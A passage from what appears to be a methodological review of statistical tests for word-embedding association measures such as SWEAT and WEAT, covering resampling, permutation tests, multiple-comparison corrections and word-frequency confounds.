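| Paragraphs without and with Ukraine | Disgust | 0.068, 0.038 | −0.030 | 0.095 | < 0.001 |
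| Paragraphs without and with Ukraine | Vermin | 0.056, 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.050 | 0.164 |

The last row has by far the largest change in cosine but is the only one that is not significant. The test compares how the two vectors relate to the vocabulary in general, which can stay much the same even when the vectors move closer together, and can change when they don't.

The p-value also depends on how many random words the researcher draws. With 1,000 words, a k of 0.05 gives p = 0.164. The same k with 5,000 words would give p < 0.0001, even with no additional news articles. This sensitivity may help explain why the same procedure found so many differences for retirees and firefighters in the other Slovenian study.

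### Resampling documents and training runs

To learn how much a result depends on the texts, a researcher has to change the texts and retrain the embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno (2018) did this in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, using four embedding methods and six corpora: two US appeals courts, two sections of the *New York Times* and two subreddits. They trained each model 50 times in each of three settings. In the first, they kept the same documents in the same order, so that only the algorithm's randomness could change the result. In the second, they shuffled the order. In the third, they used bootstrap samples, drawing as many documents as the corpus contains, with replacement, so that some documents appeared several times and about 37% were left out.

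The bootstrap increased the variation in cosine similarities for all four methods. In one set of word2vec models trained on Ninth Circuit court opinions, the ten words closest to *pregnancy* included *viability*, *fetus* and *abortion* in one run and *incarceration*, *visit* and *arrival* in another. No word was in the top ten in all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno print. A reader might conclude from the first list that judges associate pregnancy with abortion, and from the second that they associate it with prisons. The variation was greater for smaller corpora and for longer documents, since a word frequent in one long opinion and rare elsewhere disappears when the sample omits that opinion.

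These models had 100 dimensions and a window of five words, the same as in the SWEAT experiments. SWEAT should vary less than a list of nearest neighbours because it averages over hundreds of cosines, but nobody has measured by how much. The procedure would be:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of documents from each corpus.
2. Train a new embedding space on each sample, with a new random starting point.
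3. Compute SWEAT with the original word lists.
4. Repeat at least 50 times, and preferably several hundred times, to obtain a 95% interval.

Each repetition has a new starting point, so the interval covers variation between training runs as well as between documents. Repeating the training on unchanged texts shows how much of that variation comes from the algorithm alone. Betti and colleagues require a result to be significant in all five training runs, which guards against the algorithm's randomness but not against an unusual set of songs.

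If a few people wrote a large part of a subreddit, the researcher should sample authors instead of posts and include everything each sampled author wrote. Posts by one person resemble one another, and sampling them separately makes the corpus look more varied than it is.

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020), in *Argument from Old Man's View*, used a simpler check on the WEAT. They trained GloVe vectors on posts from online debate portals, trained five more models on random splits of each corpus, and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting scores. The deviation was higher for posts by women and by Black users of debate.org than for the whole site, so the scores for those groups are less reliable. Models trained on parts of a corpus vary more than models trained on all of it would. If the splits are non-overlapping fifths of the corpus, dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a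 rough estimate for the full corpus.

One of Spliethöver and Wachsmuth's results shows that an effect size can be large without being reliable. For users aged 23 and over, the WEAT on young and old people's names gave an effect size of 2.005, the highest in the comparison of user groups, but only one of the eight old people's names occurred in those users' posts. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth attribute the value above 2 to a rounding error, but the limit of 2 applies only when the target sets are the same size. With one name against eight, the limit is about 3.2. There are also only nine ways to choose which of the nine names counts as old, so the WEAT's own permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/9, or about 0.11.

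### Shuffling texts between the corpora

A bootstrap interval shows how precise a SWEAT score is. To test the null hypothesis that the two communities write alike, a researcher can shuffle texts between the two corpora. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) uses this approach to compare emoji sentiment across corpora. For each emoji, it randomly reassigns the sentiment values of individual texts between two corpora and recalculates how well the corpora agree. Its test for similarity of meaning shuffles the emoji's average vectors instead, so the sample in that test consists of emoji rather than texts.

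Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, refit their model after every shuffle, a step SWEAT would also need. They take words that people have rated for qualities such as pleasantness and find the direction in an embedding space along which the ratings rise. The cosine between two languages' directions measures how similar the languages are in this respect. To test for a difference, they pool the rated words of both languages, shuffle the language labels, fit a new direction for each group and recompute the cosine. The shuffled groups are random parts of one pool, so their directions nearly coincide. If the real cosine is lower than almost all the shuffled ones, the languages differ.

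Adapting this to SWEAT would mean pooling the posts of both communities, shuffling the community labels, training two new embedding spaces and recomputing the score. The p-value would then account for variation between documents and between training runs. Shuffling the labels by author instead of by post would account for variation between people. The test needs a lot of computation, since 1,000 shuffles require 2,000 embedding spaces, but the Reddit and newspaper corpora are small enough to make it practical.

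Shuffling texts leaves some problems unsolved. Sikora and colleagues warn that their groups are only approximately interchangeable because the word lists for the two languages have different contents, so a low p-value may reflect that instead of a difference in meaning. Two subreddits also differ in their topics, and each shuffled corpus would contain a mixture of both. The BabyBumps and Childfree posts are almost certainly not random samples from the same source. A significant result would confirm this and show that the difference affects the SWEAT score, but it would not show that attitudes are responsible.

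Sikora and colleagues also use a bootstrap to measure precision. Resampling adds noise, which lowers the cosine between the two directions, so they take only the interval's width from the bootstrap and centre the interval on the original result. For English and Polish, the 95% interval is 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance, the feeling of being in control. Bootstrapped SWEAT scores may have a similar bias, since each sample contains fewer distinct documents than the full corpus. Comparing the average bootstrapped score with the original score would show whether they do.

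### Authors as the sample

A corpus has one SWEAT score however many people contributed to it. Bento and colleagues give the example of a corpus that associates immigrants with crime. The average can be the same whether every author makes the association to some extent or a minority repeatedly use slurs while the others write neutrally.

POLAR gives each author a separate score. It adds a unique token to the start of each of an author's posts and trains a language model further, so that the token's vector summarises how that person writes. It then applies the single-category test to that vector and computes the p-value by shuffling the attribute labels. Each p-value therefore still depends on the choice of attribute words and does not measure how much an author's score would change with different posts.

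A researcher can still use the scores to compare the communities. With 500 authors in each, the researcher could shuffle the community labels among the 1,000 scores, and the p-value would then be based on variation between people. The researcher would need to use a paired comparison for authors who post in both communities, or leave them out.

POLAR cannot simply replace SWEAT, because it has no target set. It measures whether an author's language in general is closer to one attribute set than to the other, so a parent who writes lovingly about a baby and bitterly about a landlord could score near zero. To study attitudes to children, a researcher would have to use only posts that mention children, and many authors would have too few.

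### Correcting for many tests

In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 64% even if no real differences exist. Three common corrections deal with this problem, and the invented p-values 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200 show how they differ.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the first result is significant. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Under this method the first two results are significant, because 0.011 is below 0.0125 but 0.020 is above 0.0167. Both methods keep the probability of any false positives to at most 5%.

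The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 1/5 of 0.05, the second smallest with 2/5 of 0.05, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. In the example, four results are significant. Bento and colleagues use this procedure because they test each pair of attribute sets on many authors. Holm's method is more suitable for a few planned SWEAT comparisons where each result supports a separate claim.

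Correcting for multiple tests can change which results count as significant. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a comparison of language models and embedding models, two of the five planned comparisons were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01. The SWEAT article also has five tests, so its 1% level matches that threshold, and all three expected differences are significant at that level.

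The number of tests should include every target set, pole list and pair of corpora the researcher tried, whether or not the article reports the results. This number also affects how many target words and shuffles a study needs. A two-sided paired test with 12 words cannot give a p-value below about 0.0005, so with more than 102 tests no result could pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 2,000 random shuffles, the limit is 100 tests.

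Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help if the individual p-values are wrong. In the Slovenian study of news outlets, seven of the 18 comparisons for retirees and firefighters were significant, while about one would be expected by chance alone.

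## Reading the single-category scores and the SWEAT result together

Because SWEAT measures only the difference between two corpora, Bianchi and colleagues use the signs of the two summed scores to decide whether a result is polarization. They do not test whether either sum differs reliably from zero.

Opposite signs alone do not show that two corpora lean in opposite directions on a topic. A sum of learned cosines is almost never exactly zero, so every corpus appears to lean one way or the other. If the topic had no real lean in either corpus and chance alone decided the signs, they would be opposite half the time. A significant SWEAT score does not settle the question, because two scores can be far apart and on opposite sides of zero when only one is clearly different from zero. Running the single-category test in each corpus, with the same word lists, checks whether each score differs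 from zero.

This check could change the reading of the Berlusconi result. With ten positive and eight negative pole words, a single-category d must reach about 0.78 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the GloVe results for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, the denominator of d was roughly 0.05 to 0.07. Even with a denominator of 0.05, a newspaper would need an average score of 0.039 to lean significantly, so two newspapers leaning significantly in opposite directions would be at least 0.078 apart. The gap was 0.066. At most one of the two newspapers therefore leans significantly, unless cosines vary less in the Italian vectors, which is unlikely with only 100 dimensions. The difference between them would still be significant, but the evidence for polarization would be incomplete.

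### Four patterns of leaning

Wolfe and colleagues classify WEAT results by which of the two target sets lean toward a pole. A set counts as leaning if its single-category result is significant and its effect size is at least 0.2, the conventional minimum for a small effect. The second condition rarely matters, since an effect of 0.2 is significant only with about 135 or more words in each pole. The classification has four patterns:

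- **Divergent:** the two sets lean toward different poles.
- **Uniform:** both sets lean toward the same pole.
- **Singular:** one set leans and the other does not.
- **Non-Directional:** neither set leans.

A prefix gives the direction of the lean and, for Singular results, the set that leans. *A-Uniform* means both sets lean toward A, and *BY-Singular* means only the second target set, Y, leans, and it leans toward B. The ten original WEATs all have effect sizes above 1, but two are Divergent, one is Uniform, four are Singular and three are Non-Directional.

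The same patterns apply to one target set in two corpora, with the corpora replacing the target sets and SWEAT replacing the WEAT as the test of the difference. The table below gives a sentence a researcher could write in each case. It assumes that the topic scores higher in corpus 1, that a lean shared by both corpora is toward the pleasant words, and that a lean found in only one corpus is in corpus 1 and toward the pleasant words.

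| Single-category results | If SWEAT is significant | If SWEAT is not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite leanings (Divergent) | "The topic leans pleasant in corpus 1 and unpleasant in corpus 2, and the corpora differ significantly." | "The topic leans pleasant in corpus 1 and unpleasant in corpus 2, but the difference is not consistent enough across the target words to be significant." |
| Same leaning (Uniform) | "The topic leans pleasant in both corpora, and more strongly in corpus 1." | "The topic leans pleasant in both corpora, with no significant difference in strength." |
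| One corpus only (Singular) | "The topic is closer to the pleasant words in corpus 1 than in corpus 2. It leans pleasant in corpus 1, and its lean in corpus 2 is uncertain." | "The topic leans pleasant in corpus 1. Its lean in corpus 2 is uncertain, and the corpora do not differ significantly." |
| Neither corpus (Non-Directional) | "The topic is relatively closer to the pleasant words in corpus 1 than in corpus 2, with no significant lean in either." | "There is no significant lean in either corpus and no significant difference between them." |

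Only the top middle cell justifies the word "polarization". A researcher who uses the word only when all three tests are significant at the 5% level does not need to correct for the number of tests, because a false claim would have to pass all three. A correction is needed if the researcher tests two corpora and reports whichever one shows a significant association.

Two corpora can have significant leanings in opposite directions without a significant SWEAT score, because the single-category test shuffles pole words and SWEAT shuffles target words. In ordinary statistics, if one independent estimate is significantly above zero and another is significantly below it, their difference is significant too. Here, a few target words that differ greatly between the corpora could produce opposite averages while the others hardly differ. The researcher should then look at the scores of individual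 target words, since the topic may need a narrower definition.

When both corpora lean the same way, the sign of SWEAT shows only which has the higher score. Wolfe and colleagues found a similar situation in CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, when they tested pictures of White and Black people against pleasant and unpleasant words. Both sets of pictures leaned significantly toward the unpleasant words, with single-category effect sizes of −1.27 and −1.40, and the WEAT effect size was 1.05 in favour of the White group. They then put each attribute word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind". Both groups still leaned unpleasant (−0.94 and −0.87), but the WEAT effect size changed to −1.20, now in favour of the Black group. In each version, the cosine gap between the pleasant and unpleasant words was the same for both groups to two decimal places.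 A significant difference can therefore be very small, so a claim that one corpus leans "more strongly" should come with the average gap per word.

The bottom middle cell describes the four-word example, which had a single-category p-value of 0.057 in corpus 1 and a SWEAT p-value of 0.043. These results support calling the word associations in corpus 1 more favourable than those in corpus 2, but not calling them favourable in themselves.

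None of the sentences in the right-hand column say that the corpora are alike. To show that they are, a researcher would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, say 0.01 per word, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. The bootstrap of documents could provide this interval. Each repetition also gives an average score for each corpus, so the estimates of each corpus's leaning and of the difference between them would all reflect the same variation between texts.

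### Significant in one corpus but not in the other

Single-category tests can't replace SWEAT, because a significant result in one corpus and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the corpora differ. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, explained why in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. In his example, the estimated effect is 25 in one experiment, with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). In another, it is 10 with the same standard error, which is not significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, far from significant.

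Gelman and Stern developed the argument in a 2006 article in *The American Statistician*. They distinguish it from the familiar complaint that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary and gives results at 4.9% and 5.1% different labels. They point out that even a large change in the significance level can correspond to a small, non-significant change in the underlying quantity.

Suppose a topic has an average association score of 0.040 in corpus 1 and 0.032 in corpus 2, with 25 words per pole and an effect-size denominator of 0.08 in both. The single-category effect sizes are 0.50 and 0.40, and the one-sided p-values are about 0.04 and 0.08. The average scores differ by only 0.008, so saying that "the topic leans pleasant in corpus 1 but not in corpus 2" would overstate the contrast. If the topic has 12 words whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 in each corpus, SWEAT's unpaired, two-sided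 p-value is about 0.75.

The mistake is common even in research whose main purpose is a direct comparison. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference between the sexes. Only 48 articles supported the title with an appropriate direct comparison. Another 18 made the claim in the title even though their direct test was not significant.

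Of the two tests, only SWEAT directly tests the difference between corpora. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025) also tests change directly, but with a t-test. It compares a social group's average association score in Chinese texts from the five years before a historical event with the average from the five years after. The p-value is for the change itself, though it doesn't establish that the event caused the change, since a steady trend would also make the two averages differ.

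### Subtracting the two effect sizes

Another shortcut is to subtract one corpus's single-category d from the other's. Each d is an average score divided by the spread of cosines in its own embedding space, so the result depends on differences in both the average scores and the spreads. The invented cases below show how this can mislead. Each corpus entry gives the average score, the denominator and the resulting d.

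| Case | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Difference in d | SWEAT per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Equal effect sizes | 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Opposite order | 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.12 = 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

With 25 words per pole, the last case gives a significant lean in corpus 1 and a non-significant one in corpus 2, even though the average score is higher in corpus 2. A researcher who looked only at the single-category results would probably get the direction of the difference wrong. This is also why researchers have to check the sign of SWEAT before using any sentence from the Singular row of the earlier table.

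Real embedding spaces can differ just as much. In the GloVe vectors, flowers have a cosine gap of 0.04 and a d of 0.60. For pictures of flowers in CLIP, Wolfe and colleagues report a smaller gap of 0.01 but a larger d of 0.87. CLIP's cosines have standard deviations of about 0.02, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 in GloVe, so a small gap is enough for a large effect size. Two word2vec spaces with matched settings should be more similar than these two models, but the standard deviations that d divides by may still differ.

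SWEAT avoids this problem by subtracting the scores before any division, but the scores still depend on how far apart the poles are in each space. Schröder and colleagues measured the distance between the average male and average female attribute vectors in ten language models and found that it ranged from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. The averages of vectors scaled to length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the XLNet figure must come from unscaled vectors, and the range for scaled vectors is probably narrower. They nevertheless conclude that the size of an individual word's score is not comparable between models.

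They call the WEAT's effect size comparable only in the sense that its limits are the same in every embedding space. The same value of d can still correspond to different gaps in association in two spaces.

A better remedy is to divide every association score by the distance between the averaged poles in its corpus, computed from attribute vectors scaled to length 1, and then run SWEAT again on the rescaled scores. If the difference between the corpora disappears, it came mainly from the distance between the poles. If it remains about as large relative to the spread among the target words, the distance does not explain it. The rescaling leaves each corpus's single-category d unchanged because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same number.

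### Mathematics, the arts and gender since the 1810s

These distinctions matter in work with historical embeddings. Wolfe and colleagues used the HistWords embeddings, which Hamilton and colleagues had trained separately on text from each decade. They ran the WEAT on mathematics and arts words with male and female terms for every decade from the 1810s to the 1990s. They left out the 1800s because many of the words were too rare to have usable vectors.

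The WEAT effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and then rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, a level last seen in the 1920s. Read alone, these numbers suggest that a gender stereotype had almost vanished and then returned in full. The single-category results suggest a different history:

| Decades | Mathematics | Arts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810s–1890s | No significant lean | Female | Singular |
| 1900s | Male | Female | Divergent |
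| 1910s–1930s | No significant lean | Female | Singular |
| 1940s–1990s | No significant lean | No significant lean | Non-Directional |

In the 1920s, the WEAT effect size was large and the arts leaned significantly toward female terms. In the 1990s, mathematics had a single-category d of 0.38 toward male terms and the arts had a d of 0.18 toward female terms, but neither was significant. Small leanings in opposite directions can still give a large WEAT effect size when the words' scores vary little. So the equally large effect size in the 1990s reflected only a relative difference between the two target sets.

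Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the underlying pattern did not change between the 1960s and the 1990s. The classification did stay the same, since both decades are Non-Directional, but the scores could still have moved toward male terms for mathematics without becoming significant in either decade. Inferring stability from two non-significant results has the same weakness as inferring a difference from one significant and one non-significant result.

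The other boundaries in the table need similar caution. The arts category leans significantly toward female terms in 13 of the 19 decades, far more often than chance would produce, but its loss of significance in the 1940s does not prove that the association dropped sharply then. Mathematics leans significantly toward male terms only in the 1900s. About one false positive is expected in 19 tests at the 5% level, so the 1900s result may be one.

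Testing for a change between the 1960s and the 1990s would take two SWEATs, one on the mathematics words and one on the arts words, with the two decades as the corpora and male and female terms as the poles. Together they would also explain the change in the WEAT's unstandardised statistic:

WEAT in the 1990s − WEAT in the 1960s = SWEAT for mathematics − SWEAT for the arts

Both SWEATs subtract the 1960s scores from the 1990s scores. If only the mathematics words had moved toward male terms, the first SWEAT would be positive and the second close to zero. If only the arts words had moved toward female terms, the first would be close to zero and the second negative. Either change would raise the WEAT, so its effect size does not show which one happened. The equation does not hold for effect sizes, so it cannot be used to divide the rise from 0.07 to 1.25 between mathematics and the arts. Part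 of that rise could come from a narrower spread of scores in the 1990s.

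## Word frequency and other sources of a spurious difference

A target set can have different association scores in two corpora even if both groups of writers feel the same way about the topic. One group may use the target words more often, use more negative vocabulary overall, or write about different events. Researchers have studied word frequency the most, partly because it appears to explain away a set of results that had looked convincing.

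### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied the WEAT to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets for a good embedding of their own, so the researchers first trained word2vec on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times and averaged the scores. The target sets were European American and African American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the poles, so a higher score means more anti-Black bias.

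The study compared each area's score with five other measures. Implicit bias is the average result of local people who took a race IAT online, and explicit bias is how much more warmly the same people said they felt toward white Americans than toward Black Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from white respondents to a national survey. Residential segregation is the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

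The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher on the WEAT is on average 0.23 standard deviations higher on the other measure. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Controls in the regression | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
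| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five associations remain significant with the standard controls, which are poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region. They all lose significance once the regression includes the share of name occurrences in an area's tweets that come from the African American list.

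Areas with more anti-Black bias on the WEAT had *less* racial resentment and *less* opposition to affirmative action, which was already a reason to doubt that the WEAT measures prejudice.

Van Loon and colleagues propose that word frequency produces the associations in the first row. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words, regardless of how people write about those who have it. African American names are rarest in tweets from areas with few Black residents, so WEAT bias scores are highest there. The Black share of the population is also correlated with many of the other measures, so the scores are correlated with those measures too.

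They call the measured bias a complete methodological artefact, but the regressions alone can't support so strong a claim. The coefficient for implicit bias falls from 0.23 to 0.06, but the coefficient for segregation falls only to −0.12. That is the same value as with the standard controls, and only its significance changes. Controlling for name frequency would also weaken a real association if prejudice were greater where fewer Black people live, because the Black share of the population and the Black share of names are closely related. Deciding between these explanations requires changing the frequencies while keeping everything else the same.

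### How frequency enters the cosine

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst derive a frequency effect from the lengths of the vectors. Take one attribute word per pole, x and y, and a target word w that the corpus associates equally with both. In an ideal word2vec space, which reproduces the corpus's co-occurrence statistics exactly, the products w · x and w · y are then equal. The association score divides these products by the vectors' lengths:

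s(w, {x}, {y}) = (1 / |w|) × (w · x / |x| − w · y / |y|)

The squared length of a word's vector is approximately a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency. If x and y differ in frequency, they therefore differ in length, and a word w that has the same dot product with both gets a nonzero score unless that product is zero. For example, if both dot products are 2 and the lengths are |w| = 2, |x| = 4 and |y| = 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, so w scores 0.05 despite having no real preference.

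Ethayarajh and his co-authors point out that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because *man* and *woman* or *boy* and *girl* occur about equally often in most corpora. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are not naturally matched in frequency this way.

The argument applies directly to the single-category test, whose numerator is the average of these scores. SWEAT is less vulnerable to this error. If x and y have lengths of 4 and 5 in both corpora, and w has the same products with them, the error of 0.05 cancels. The full error remains if the lengths are equal in only one corpus. The pleasant words in a SWEAT comparison can therefore be more frequent than the unpleasant ones, as long as the imbalance is similar in both corpora. Real spaces of 100 or 300 dimensions do not reproduce a corpus exactly, so the formula does not show how large the error is in a particular study.

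The same paper proposes an alternative, the relational inner product association. It projects a word onto the direction that separates pairs such as *man* and *woman*, without dividing by the lengths of the attribute vectors. It is less suitable for pleasantness because *sunrise* and *filth* are not a pair in the way *man* and *woman* are.

The paper also proves that with one word in each target set, the WEAT's effect size is always at its limit of 2 or −2, however close the two scores are, because there is no variation within the sets. The same is true of SWEAT with a single target word. Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give 1.41 or −1.41 instead. The single-category d still varies as usual with one word, because its denominator comes from the attribute words.

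### Experiments that change only the frequencies

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia to isolate the effect of frequency. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on five shuffled versions and computed association scores with eight female and eight male words as the poles.

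No word in such a text has a real association with either gender. Frequent words still leaned male, and the lean grew with frequency, becoming large above about 10,000 occurrences. In the GloVe vectors, rare words leaned female. The researchers attribute this to the frequencies of the pole words themselves, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million.

This result complicates a well-known finding from the single-category test. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in the vocabulary are more associated with men than with women, and took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. Some of that 77% could arise because *he* and *his* are so common. The imbalance in pronouns is a kind of masculine default, but it can be measured by counting, and it does not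 show that people use the other frequent words in a more masculine way. Training embeddings on a shuffled copy of the same text would show how much of the 77% can arise from word frequency alone.

In a companion study, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of one attribute word in otherwise normal text. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* stayed above 3 million. The surviving sentences were a random sample, so *he* still appeared in the same kinds of context. The scores of 4,384 words, with *she* and *he* as the poles, changed in a different way for each embedding method:

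- With word2vec, frequent words moved toward *she* as *he* became rarer, and the others hardly moved.
- With fastText, words of every frequency moved toward *she*, until all of them leaned female.
- With GloVe, frequent words moved toward *she* and rare words toward *he*. At the lowest frequency of *he*, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*.

The pattern was similar when the poles were *african* and *european* or *rich* and *poor*. Changing the training settings did not remove the problem. In shuffled text, cosine similarity depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of method and settings that the researchers tried.

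These experiments establish that frequency can change association scores, which the Twitter regressions could only suggest. They do not show that frequency explains any particular SWEAT result. The most extreme condition made *he* more than a thousand times rarer, and common pleasant and unpleasant words are unlikely to differ nearly that much between two forums in the same language. Each pole also had only one word, and some of the errors may cancel out in longer lists.

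### A shift common to all words

The fastText result illustrates a danger specific to comparisons between corpora. Suppose that every word's association score is 0.03 lower in corpus 2 than in corpus 1 because of frequency, general tone or training differences. Any set of 12 target words would then have a SWEAT score of 12 × 0.03 = 0.36, whatever the words are about.

The significance test doesn't rule out a spurious difference. If the words' scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 within each corpus, the unpaired two-sided p-value is about 0.02. The paired test gives 0.0005, since all 12 differences have the same sign. Resampling documents doesn't help either, because the shift is present in every sample.

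A control set can remove it. This is a second target set, C, that the researcher expects not to differ between the corpora. One subtracts its average gap per word from that of the target set T:

adjusted difference = SWEAT(T) / |T| − SWEAT(C) / |C|

If the target words differ by 0.05 per word and the control words by 0.03, the adjusted difference is 0.02. Adjusting each pair of Reddit communities with the unexpected topic as the control set widens the gap on capitalism from 0.047 to 0.068 per word and narrows the gap on parenting from 0.062 to 0.028.

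As in the example of mathematics and the arts, the difference between two SWEATs equals the difference between two WEAT contrasts, one in each corpus, with the control set as the second target set. The adjustment therefore brings back the ambiguity that the single-category test and SWEAT were meant to avoid. A positive value can mean that the target words score higher in corpus 1 or that the control words score lower there. A study should report both SWEATs and their difference.

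The adjusted difference needs its own test. A significant SWEAT for the target set and a nonsignificant one for the control set do not establish that the two sets differ, because, as Gelman and Stern pointed out, the difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result may not itself be significant. One way to test the adjusted difference is to calculate each word's difference between the corpora, pool the differences of the target and control words, and reassign them at random to two groups of the original sizes. The null hypothesis is that the target words shift no more than the control words do.

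The control words should match the target words in frequency, preferably in both corpora, because a shift can affect some words more than others. In the word2vec experiment, it affected mainly frequent words, so a control set of rare words would not have revealed it. *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings* (2023) applies the same principle to changes in meaning. Its raw change scores correlate strongly with frequency, so it ranks each word only against words whose frequency is within a fixed factor of its own.

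For SWEAT, one could draw 1,000 random sets of 12 words with the same frequencies as the target words and count how many have a gap at least as large. This would show whether the target set stands out from the general vocabulary, but the test would probably be too easy to pass. The associations of words on one topic tend to shift in the same direction between corpora, while the shifts of 12 unrelated words partly cancel, so almost any coherent topic would look unusual by comparison. Several control sets, each about a single topic, would be a fairer standard.

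### Word senses and subject matter

A control set removes only what it shares with the target set, so it cannot correct for a target word that has a different meaning in each corpus. *A Wind of Change* (Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of German *Form*, which usually means "shape" but in cooking texts mostly means "baking tin". A comparison of attitudes that included this word would partly compare attitudes toward shapes with attitudes toward baking tins.

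Subject matter can have the same effect without any change in meaning. On a forum for pregnant women, many posts about *birth* will mention pain and complications, which brings *birth* closer to unpleasant words even though the writers are looking forward to having a child. A researcher can't detect this from the scores alone and has to find out which texts produced them.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to do so for the WEAT. They define a document's contribution as the effect size with the document in the corpus minus the effect size without it. Computing this exactly would mean retraining the embedding once for every document. They instead approximate it for GloVe:

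1. Subtract the document's co-occurrence counts from those of the whole corpus.
2. Estimate how the vectors of the test's target and attribute words would move in response, with the model's other parameters held fixed.
3. Recompute the effect size with the moved vectors.

They tested the method on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and on Simple English Wikipedia by removing sets of documents and retraining the embeddings. The predicted and actual changes in effect size were almost perfectly correlated (r² of at least 0.985). Removing a set changed the effect size significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

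A small number of articles can determine the result. In the newspaper corpus, the WEAT of science and arts words against male and female terms had an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 0.07% of articles that contributed most to it reversed its sign. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the articles were chosen for their influence on GloVe.

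Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences raised the score. Interviews with female doctors and scientists lowered it, as did an article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for those words would have missed them.

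Many of the influential articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their lists. Brunet and colleagues found that the rarer a word is, the more its position changes when documents are removed (r² = 0.828 with the logarithm of its frequency). Each target word has equal weight in the average, so a few articles about astronomy can affect the result more than many articles about physics.

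The same approach would suit SWEAT, whose score is a difference between two sums. If the embedding spaces are trained separately, removing a post from one community changes only that community's sum, so the researcher can trace each sum to its own documents. With compass training, the post also affects the shared output vectors, so removing it changes both sums. The approximation would have to be adapted, since it applies to GloVe and the SWEAT experiments used word2vec.

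Removing the articles that contribute most to any average will lower it, so the reversal at 0.07% does not prove that those articles were misleading or that the original association was false. Reading the articles is more informative than deleting them. If the documents that lower the Berlusconi score in *La Repubblica* were court reports, for example, the gap between the newspapers might reflect how much each covered the trials rather than how each judged him.

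### Matching, downsampling and shuffling

Researchers have proposed several checks for these problems, and each deals with only some of them.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pole lists of similar frequency | A lean that arises because one pole is more common | Differences in general tone, word senses or subject matter |
| Downsampling words to equal counts in both corpora | Unequal frequencies of the tested words as the cause | Differences in general tone, word senses or subject matter |
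| Shuffling words within each corpus | A difference as small as frequency alone produces | Differences in general tone, word senses or subject matter |
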